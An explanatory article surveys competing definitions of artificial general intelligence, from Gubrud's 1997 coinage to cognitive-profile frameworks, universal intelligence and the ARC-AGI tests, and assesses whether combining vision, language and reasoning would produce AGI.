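# Defining artificial general intelligence, and whether combining vision, language and reasoning produces it

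## The term AGI and the claim that it can be built by combining parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers have used the term since the late 1990s but still do not agree on its exact meaning. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Under other definitions, today's systems still lack essential faculties.

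One common view, referred to here as the combination claim, is that joining human-level vision, language and reasoning in a machine would produce human-level general intelligence. On this view, the machine should be able to think about anything a person can, including its own design, and could then improve itself.

### Basic concepts

Almost every system in this debate is a neural network, a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. A training program sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, and the training program measures how far that output is from the right one, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples.

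A language model is a neural network that has learned from text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write a reply, it repeatedly predicts what comes next and adds it to the text. Good prediction requires grammar and, as Musser points out, considerable knowledge of the world. For example, a network that reliably completes "the capital of Peru is" must have stored a fact about Peru.

A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images, sound or movement, and a model that handles more than one is multimodal. *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* (Thompson, 2026) describes a recent example, Google's Gemini Omni, which can take images, audio, video and text together and produce a video.

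A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems with one another or with people. A high score means little if the answers were in the system's training data, which is why Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want test items kept private.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. With a harness, it can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, favour testing the whole system, including the harness. They admit this is awkward, because the same model then counts as more intelligent inside a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A harness is also one way of combining parts, so the claim that AGI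 can be built by combining parts does not have to be about a single network.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how coming technologies might upset the military balance. The paper defines it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Its examples include managing a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle.

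*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) objects that this definition mixes what a system can do with how it works, because it requires brain-like complexity. The objection is fair to the first condition but less so to Gubrud's intention, since his paper goes on to explain that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, and that what matters is whether they can take over the tasks. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote the definition, which makes it look broader than Gubrud made it.

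The term did not spread from that paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Burnell's co-authors, came up with it independently in 2001, according to Burnell and colleagues. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers the date as "2002 or so". He and Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. He didn't like Legg's suggestion much, but soon decided it was better than the others.

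The term "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, had two drawbacks. It implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed inaccurate for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests aim to measure. That association fits a little awkwardly with the claim that AGI can be built by combining parts, since g is a single quantity.

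*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) gave a name to a body of work that had lacked one. Its definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, covers systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve many kinds of complex problem in many settings. They must also learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". The definition emphasizes learning and, unlike Gubrud's, does not use humans as a yardstick.

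The preface opens with a complaint by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Such specialists are usually called narrow AI. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could play only chess. A large language model is general by comparison, since users can ask it almost any question, even if it answers poorly. Breadth and skill are therefore separate. Musser illustrates this with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

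### The combination claim as an argument

Minsky's complaint suggests a remedy, which is to stop building specialists one by one and start joining them. Whether that would produce general intelligence depends on four premises:

1. General intelligence consists of separable abilities.
2. Engineers can build each of these abilities at human level.
3. Joined together, the abilities give general reasoning, with nothing essential missing.
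4. The resulting system can improve itself.

There is some evidence that mental abilities are separable in people. Musser reports that brain damage can destroy a person's language but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Yet Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Abilities could therefore be separable in human minds but not in the machines people are building. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties so that they can test each one. Being able to test faculties separately doesn't show that they can be built separately, and Burnell and colleagues add that the faculties overlap and build on one another.

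Whether a system has each ability at human level depends on which humans it is compared with. O'Reilly's 2022 essay *Closer to AGI?* notes that people expect an AGI to beat the best chess and Go players, even though its author is only fair at chess and poor at Go, and is presumably still intelligent. A system could match an ordinary adult in every ability and still fall far short of the experts in each.

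The claim that AGI can be built by combining parts depends mostly on the premise that nothing essential is missing. The O'Reilly essay illustrates why with a chess program joined to a language model, so that a user can ask why the program rejected a particular move. Even if both parts are excellent, the answer may be worthless if the chess program passes on only its chosen move and not its reasons. The language model could easily produce a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with the actual choice. The connection between the parts therefore has to carry the right information, which is a further engineering problem that neither part solves alone.

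The list of vision, language and reasoning may also leave out whole abilities. Burnell and colleagues identify ten faculties, which include perception and reasoning. Language falls partly under generation, their term for producing speech, text and actions. But the ten also include learning, memory, attention and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably be unable to do some things most people can do. Anyone who thinks vision, language and reasoning are enough has to argue either that the other faculties come with those three or that general intelligence doesn't require them.

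The idea of AGI has been linked to self-improvement from the start. Gubrud's paper describes the prospect that systems with human-level knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers on their own improvement, outperform people at it and set off "an explosion of intelligence", an idea it connects with the writer Vernor Vinge. A library catalogue's description of *Artificial general intelligence* lists "self-improving" among the marks of general intelligence itself. If self-improvement belongs to the definition, the last premise of the argument becomes true by definition, and combining the parts has to achieve much more before the result counts as AGI. It seems better to leave self-improvement out of the definition, because most people are generally intelligent but could not design a better neural network.

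The four premises are logically independent if the third is read as the conditional claim that if engineers had all the parts and joined them, nothing essential would be missing. Human abilities might be separable even if every attempt to build one of them fails. Engineers might build all the parts and find that joining them does not produce general intelligence. Or the combined system might be as general as a human mind but no better at AI research than the average human. The combination claim can fail at any of these points, and evidence for one premise does not support the others. A record score on a vision benchmark, for example, supports only the premise that each ability can be built. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

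Even if the argument fails, AGI may still be possible. If abilities turn out not to be separable, a single network that learns everything together might achieve it.

### Who holds the claim, and in which version

In May 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented Gato, a single network that could perform some 600 tasks, including chatting, labelling images, playing games and controlling a robot arm. A columnist at The Next Web compared it to a video game console with 600 games stored on it. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter on 14 May: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient, with faster sampling, smarter memory, innovative data and "more modalities", and that solving these problems "is what will deliver AGI".

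This view resembles the combination claim in its conviction that no essential idea is missing, but it differs in other ways. De Freitas had in mind one network that takes on more and more modalities, not separate modules (parts that each do one job and pass on the result). Reasoning didn't need its own module either, since de Freitas thought big networks could easily create and manipulate symbols. The thread also doesn't mention self-improvement.

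Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of this approach, answered that Gato still mixed moments of brilliance with "absolute discomprehension", and that builders of AGI would have to learn from how humans reason and understand the physical world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also thought that fundamental concepts were missing, and rejected the phrase "general intelligence", arguing that all humans are specialised. Marcus was describing the mistakes of 2022 models, which are weak evidence now. Whether something is missing in principle is a separate question, which bigger models alone were never going to settle to everyone's satisfaction.

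Among laboratory heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closest to describing AGI as a combination of parts. On the company's podcast in December 2025, in an episode that Versolexis transcribed, he named the projects nearest to AGI: the language model Gemini 3, an image generator built on it, and world models, which simulate how surroundings change and respond. He said the next step was to "converge all of those different projects into one big model", which might become "a candidate for Proto-AGI". In another interview, quoted in aipositive's *Decoding DeepMind's Vision*, he also spoke of the need for "some thinking or planning or reasoning capability on top".

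But Hassabis doubts that combining modalities will be enough. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that Gemini was multimodal from the beginning and that the plan was to eventually bring video, images and other modalities together in one model, but that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were better memory, better long-term planning, more efficient use of the text a model can take in at once, and continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining lasting knowledge and skills after training ends. He was certain that large models trained on broad data would be a key component of AGI, but leaned towards thinking they would not be the only one.

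That difference separates two versions of the combination claim. The strong version holds that vision, language and reasoning are sufficient, while the weak version holds that they are necessary but that other things are needed too. Hassabis holds something like the weak version. De Freitas was closer to the strong one, although his list also included memory. *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (Spiegel, 2025, in The Gradient) criticizes the strong version, the hope of "summing together general models of narrow modalities". Agüera y Arcas requires the fewest parts and suggests that mastering language alone can lead to the broader capacity.

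Different evidence counts against the weak and strong versions. A single essential ability outside the list would refute the strong version, while the weak version fails if something can be generally intelligent without one of the three. People blind from birth have general intelligence, so vision in the literal sense cannot be necessary for it, at least in humans. The weak version is easier to defend if "vision" means an understanding of space and physical objects, which people can also get through touch and movement. Hassabis argues along these lines on the podcast, saying that much about how things move and fit together is hard to put into words and rarely appears in text. By May 2026 he was describing such understanding as a requirement, telling Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world".

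Whether combining these parts produces AGI also depends on the definition. Under Gubrud's, a system qualifies by doing the work, and sight, language and reasoning could conceivably cover most of it. Under the 2007 definition, a system that cannot learn to solve new kinds of problems is not an AGI, however well it sees, speaks and reasons.

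## AGI defined by a profile of human abilities

Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so an obvious way to define AGI is to list human abilities and compare machines with people on each one. Three proposals of this kind have appeared since 2023. They differ in which people they compare machines with, how they divide the mind into abilities, and whether they combine the results into a single score.

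### Levels of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine earlier definitions, including Gubrud's, and drew six principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover skill as well as breadth. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. An ability should count once it has been demonstrated, even if the system hasn't been deployed. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life. The definition should also mark stages of progress towards AGI, not just the endpoint.

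These principles lead to a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online crowds of human workers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
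| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the 50th percentile harder to reach than it sounds. In programming, a system has to match the median programmer, since the median adult can't program at all.

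Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. OpenAI's definition, which requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits "Exceptional AGI" better. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. That rating is now out of date, because several generations of models have been released since.

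To earn a level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks, or how many. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent even though each person performs unevenly. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. They recommend a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. Showing that a system falls short of a level is much easier than showing that it has reached one, since a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

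The grid's most obvious weakness is that it has only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. Their scale runs from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the entire range of human cognitive tasks. They rate AlphaGo G.1 because it plays only Go, and a Waymo self-driving car G.2 because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3 because they work across several different domains.

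The objection is fair to the grid but less so to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be of any width. The G scale has its own weakness, since it gives two language models of very different quality the same rating. Scoring each ability separately shows both breadth and skill, so there is no need to choose between the two scales.

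### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They turned to psychology to make this measurable. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), this was unusual because AI researchers had debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human tests.

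Psychologists who study intelligence give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, and to a lesser extent on tests of reasoning or memory. Psychologists then use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that could explain these correlations. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory draws on more than a century of such studies. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow it to some degree.

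Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each one a tenth of the total score, so that 100% means AGI. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The last column below shows what GPT-5's scores would be if it got full marks for reasoning, vision and hearing and everything else stayed the same.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, three abilities perfected |
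|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% | **10%** |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information | 0% | 0% | 0% |
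| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% | **10%** |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% | **10%** |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** | **70%** |

The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, a figure that some later work still uses.

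Many of the tests are easy for people. One asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Others involve picking the shape that matches a rotated one, or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. To test long-term storage, a grader might ask what topic came up in yesterday's conversation. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. Anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may well reach different totals.

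The thought experiment is a rough test of the combination claim. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing. Perfect vision would add six points and perfect reasoning three. Perfect hearing, which the combination claim doesn't require, would add another four, bringing the total to 70%. Of the thirty missing points, ten are for long-term storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory and retrieval, and one for general knowledge.

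The 70% is approximate because the abilities overlap. Eight of the ten points for working memory involve images, sounds or a mixture of modalities, and several of the speed tests require a quick response to a picture or a voice. If perfect sight and hearing also led to full marks for working memory and speed, the total would be 83%, with long-term storage still at zero.

Under this definition, the strong version of the combination claim fails unless memory develops along with the other abilities. There is no sign of this in the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Between the two models, reasoning rose from zero to seven points and vision from zero to four, while memory storage didn't change.

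These scores are out of date, however. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Astra would probably improve on at least one of GPT-5's scores, its zero on adaptation, which is the part of on-the-spot reasoning that involves working out an unstated rule from feedback. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments in which a system must infer the goal for itself, and 99.9% with a different harness. The two tests differ, so this result can't replace the zero, but a model that does so well on ARC-AGI-3 would be unlikely to score zero on adaptation.

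### Jagged profiles and the trouble with averages

GPT-5's scores range from 0 to 10 out of 10. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. Todd also uses the word in *Do we already have AGI?* to describe the models of 2026, which are superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. Hendrycks and colleagues find that models do best where training data is plentiful, as in general knowledge and mathematics, and worst in basic cognitive functions such as memory.

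GPT-5's scores are also jagged within single abilities. Its six points for hearing come from full marks for recognising speech and two out of three for the quality of its own voice. It gets nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. Superhuman skill doesn't raise the score, because each ability is capped at 10%. A model that could outdo every living mathematician would get the same ten points for mathematics as one that could handle school algebra and calculus.

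When the profile is this uneven, the overall score depends heavily on how the ten scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, which amounts to taking the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The two means also differ in less extreme cases. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean is 30%.

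Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board, and that the arithmetic mean exaggerates how close a lopsided system has come to it. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes both of these means. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each between 0 and 1, the average with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

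Mₚ is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts. Since no single value of p is obviously right, Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

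The direction of the correction seems right, but the exact figures are less reliable. The formula doesn't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. The paper lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% only because of this substitution, and the true value is zero. A replacement a thousand times smaller would halve the 16%. The substitution affects the coherence score less, and with a true zero GPT-5 would get about 22%.

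A bigger problem is that the coherence score depends so heavily on one entry. Fourati simulates a system that matches GPT-5 except that its long-term storage rises from 0% to 30% of the human level. The ordinary average rises by three percentage points, while the coherence score, calculated from the formula, more than doubles to roughly 54%. By that measure, a modest memory upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Neither average probably captures the upgrade's real value.

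As further support, Fourati notes that the coherence scores are closer than the ordinary averages to the models' results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a set of very hard language tasks. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two models on two different benchmarks, and there is no particular reason why solving 20% of the puzzles on a test should mean having 20% of general intelligence.

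Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the worry about averages. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. (Fourati's measure would give that system a little under 40%.) They provide the total for convenience and recommend reporting the cognitive profile alongside it. But people remember the single number. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article that presents the framework to a wider audience, describes GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". That phrase suggests steady progress, which the profile doesn't support, since some of the abilities were finished and one had not begun.

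### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a framework that gives no total score. They think earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions serve goal-directed behaviour and include planning, suppressing unhelpful responses and switching between ways of thinking. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once. A system might do well on every basic faculty and still fail to use them together. Anyone who claims that combining vision, language and reasoning produces AGI has to rule out this failure.

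Burnell and colleagues' list divides the mind quite differently from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as Hendrycks and colleagues apply it. It treats memory, including general knowledge, as one of ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count three memory abilities. It also includes learning, attention and metacognition as separate faculties. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it for every task.

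Their protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks that vary in format and difficulty, each aimed at a particular ability, and an outside party verifies the results. Second, they give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Third, for each of the ten faculties, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms. These percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

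On this approach, a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness. One above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They also want each result reported with an estimate of its uncertainty, because the same system can give very different answers to a repeated question.

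Being above the median in all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being an average person, and most people would fail it despite having general intelligence. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities do correlate, which raises the share. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Most people would also fall short of a perfect score from Hendrycks and colleagues, who acknowledge that 100% represents mastery of every tested area and not just a college degree.

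The choice of comparison group can also have the opposite effect. Burnell's sample would include people who left school at 18 and never used calculus again, whereas Morris and colleagues would compare a system's calculus only with that of skilled adults. A system could therefore beat the median in Burnell's sample but fall far below the median among skilled adults.

So far the framework is a plan for measurement. Its three published profiles belong to hypothetical systems, and several faculties had no good tests when the paper was published. To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These five abilities, which make up half the profile, had the largest shortage of tests.

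### Objections to a human yardstick

All of these definitions assume that categories developed for people also suit machines. Factor analysis gives limited support for this, because it shows which abilities vary together among people, who all have the same basic kind of brain. It doesn't show how a mind has to be built, and abilities could vary together in quite different patterns across AI models. GPT-5's combination of perfect mathematics and no long-term storage would be extraordinary in a person, and human test data provides almost no basis for predicting its effects.

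A test may also measure different things in a person and a machine. Repeating a list of words strains human memory, but a language model has the list in its input. People have to make out letters by sight or touch to read, while language models take in text directly. Morris and colleagues warn that many human tests may not be valid for computers, and would want to check each one before using it.

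Some evidence suggests, however, that abilities rise together in AI models, as they do in people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train them. But this may be simply because bigger training runs improve almost everything, which would not show that machines have the same underlying abilities as humans.

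Defenders of the approach don't claim that human abilities fit machines perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that narrow tests can expose weaknesses that a system's workarounds would otherwise hide. Burnell and colleagues describe their list as a starting point. They expect that some aspects of human cognition will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities missing from the list, such as perceiving distances directly by laser. The faculties on their list describe what a system achieves, so a machine could in principle score well on memory using a mechanism nothing like a brain's.

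This is a reasonable defence of the profile as a diagnostic tool, because it is useful to know that a system can't remember what happened yesterday, however its mind is structured. It is a weaker defence of the profile as a definition, because a system with a mind unlike ours might do everything people need from AGI and still fail several of the tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they weighted the abilities equally to emphasize breadth, and that other schemes could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference to GPT-5's total. Leaving out speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, would raise it from 57% to 60%, and counting long-term storage twice would lower it to about 52%. The choice of which abilities to list matters more. Splitting memory into three abilities gives it 30% of the total, three times the weight of on-the-spot reasoning, even though each listed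 ability counts equally. The examples are also culturally biased because they are specific to English, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adapting them to other languages and cultures.

These definitions largely leave out physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. Morris and colleagues agree that AGI shouldn't require physical tasks, but they say that being able to do them makes a system more general, and that some cognitive abilities may depend on experience with a body. Burnell and colleagues go a little further and include motor control in generation, one of their basic faculties, so a system with no body to move lacks part of that faculty.

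## AGI defined by the ability to learn new tasks

A cognitive profile records what a system can do when it is tested. Two systems could have identical profiles even though one learned each skill from a handful of examples and the other needed millions. The first would probably do much better on a task that nobody had thought to test. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and treat existing skills as, at best, evidence of it.

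Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern what an AI can already do or what it can learn to do. They also sort the definitions by scope, from anything at all to the important things humans can do.

### Universal intelligence

The definition with the widest scope comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in 2007 in *Universal Intelligence*. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. An environment is whatever produces those observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess against a particular opponent. Legg and Hutter limit the rewards so that the total an agent can earn in any environment lies between 0 and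 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves the environment's weight in the sum.

An environment with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8 and one with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, so the simpler environment counts 128 times as much. Across the two, an agent that earns every reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores 0.125, while an agent that does the reverse scores about 0.001. Even raising the reward in the simple environment from 0.50 to 0.51 adds more to the score than earning every reward in the complex one. Realistic environments need programs much longer than ten bits,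 but a seven-bit difference always gives the same ratio.

Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, but Legg and Hutter prevent them from outweighing the simple ones in total. They use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all environments add up to at most 1. A finite number of environments therefore carries 99% of the total weight, and the infinitely many others share the rest.

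Learning doesn't appear in the formula, but an agent needs it to score well. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to work this out from what it observes, and it often can't recover the rewards it misses in the meantime. A program that has memorized one game can earn rewards in that game but earns very little in other environments.

The best-known objection is that no program can compute K. Finding a short program for an environment shows that K is at most that program's length. Proving that no shorter program exists would require knowing what every shorter program eventually does, including those that run for ever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Legg and Hutter accepted that turning their definition into a working test posed practical challenges. AGI Society lists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime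 Universal Intelligence Test as one attempt to get closer to such a test. It generates interactive environments automatically and is designed for agents with very different speeds and levels of intelligence.

The other, more damaging objection is that a program's length depends on the reference machine that runs it. One machine might have a built-in command for chess, while another would need thousands of lines of code. The values of K on any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them, but with even a 100-bit translator, an environment's weight could differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. If a different machine gave the two environments above K = 10 and K = 3, the ranking of the two agents would reverse. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any agent a computer can run can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is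 chosen to suit it. Most such machines would be bizarre, but the formula doesn't exclude them.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that every definition of AGI depends on a choice about which tasks matter most. A claim that a system is general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mixture of tasks can mean that a system no longer counts as an AGI. For example, a system that exactly meets a required success rate of 99% will fall below it if it faces slightly more of the tasks it fails.

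### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a definition with a narrower scope in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet identifies intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. In outline, a system's intelligence on one task is

(skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

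and its intelligence overall is the average across the range. Prior knowledge is what the system already has that helps with the task, whether its designers built it in or it came from earlier training. Experience is what the system takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the examples the system has practised on. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and one needs a tenth as much knowledge and experience as the other, it counts as ten times as intelligent on that task.

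The definition separates skill from the ability to learn because developers can raise a program's skill without making it better at learning. They can write more rules by hand or collect more training data until the program performs as well as they like. Much of the intelligence behind Deep Blue's chess, for example, belonged to its engineers. In the extreme case, a table that stores the answer to every test question has perfect skill but zero intelligence, because nothing is left for it to generalize to.

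A network can gain skill at a test with little computation when its developers supply prior knowledge and many training examples. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million adjustable weights, tiny by current standards, trained only on visual puzzles from the test Chollet designed. Its developers built the puzzles' two-dimensional layout into the network and made more training examples by altering existing ones. Training and answering together took about four hours on one chip, and the network solved roughly 76% of the test's public evaluation puzzles. Much of what the developers supplied is prior knowledge in Chollet's sense, and the network can do nothing except solve these puzzles. But it still had to infer a new rule for each puzzle, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

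Chollet's full formula also measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. Estimating the prior knowledge of a model trained on a large part of the internet is nearly impossible. Chollet's practical solution was to design tasks that most knowledge doesn't help with.

### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle has usually two to six pairs of example grids, showing a grid before and after a rule is applied. The solver has to infer the rule, such as "remove everything except the largest shape", and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from one puzzle to the next. Solvers need only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, which people acquire in early childhood.

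ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition built around these tests, the organizers checked that people could solve them. Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers recruited members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved.

AI systems now have little room left to improve on either test. On the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In the competition, whose winning entries can run without an internet connection, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

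The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small games without instructions. At each turn the system receives a 64-by-64 grid of numbers, which stand for colours, and a list of permitted actions. The system has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI much as Chollet does, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

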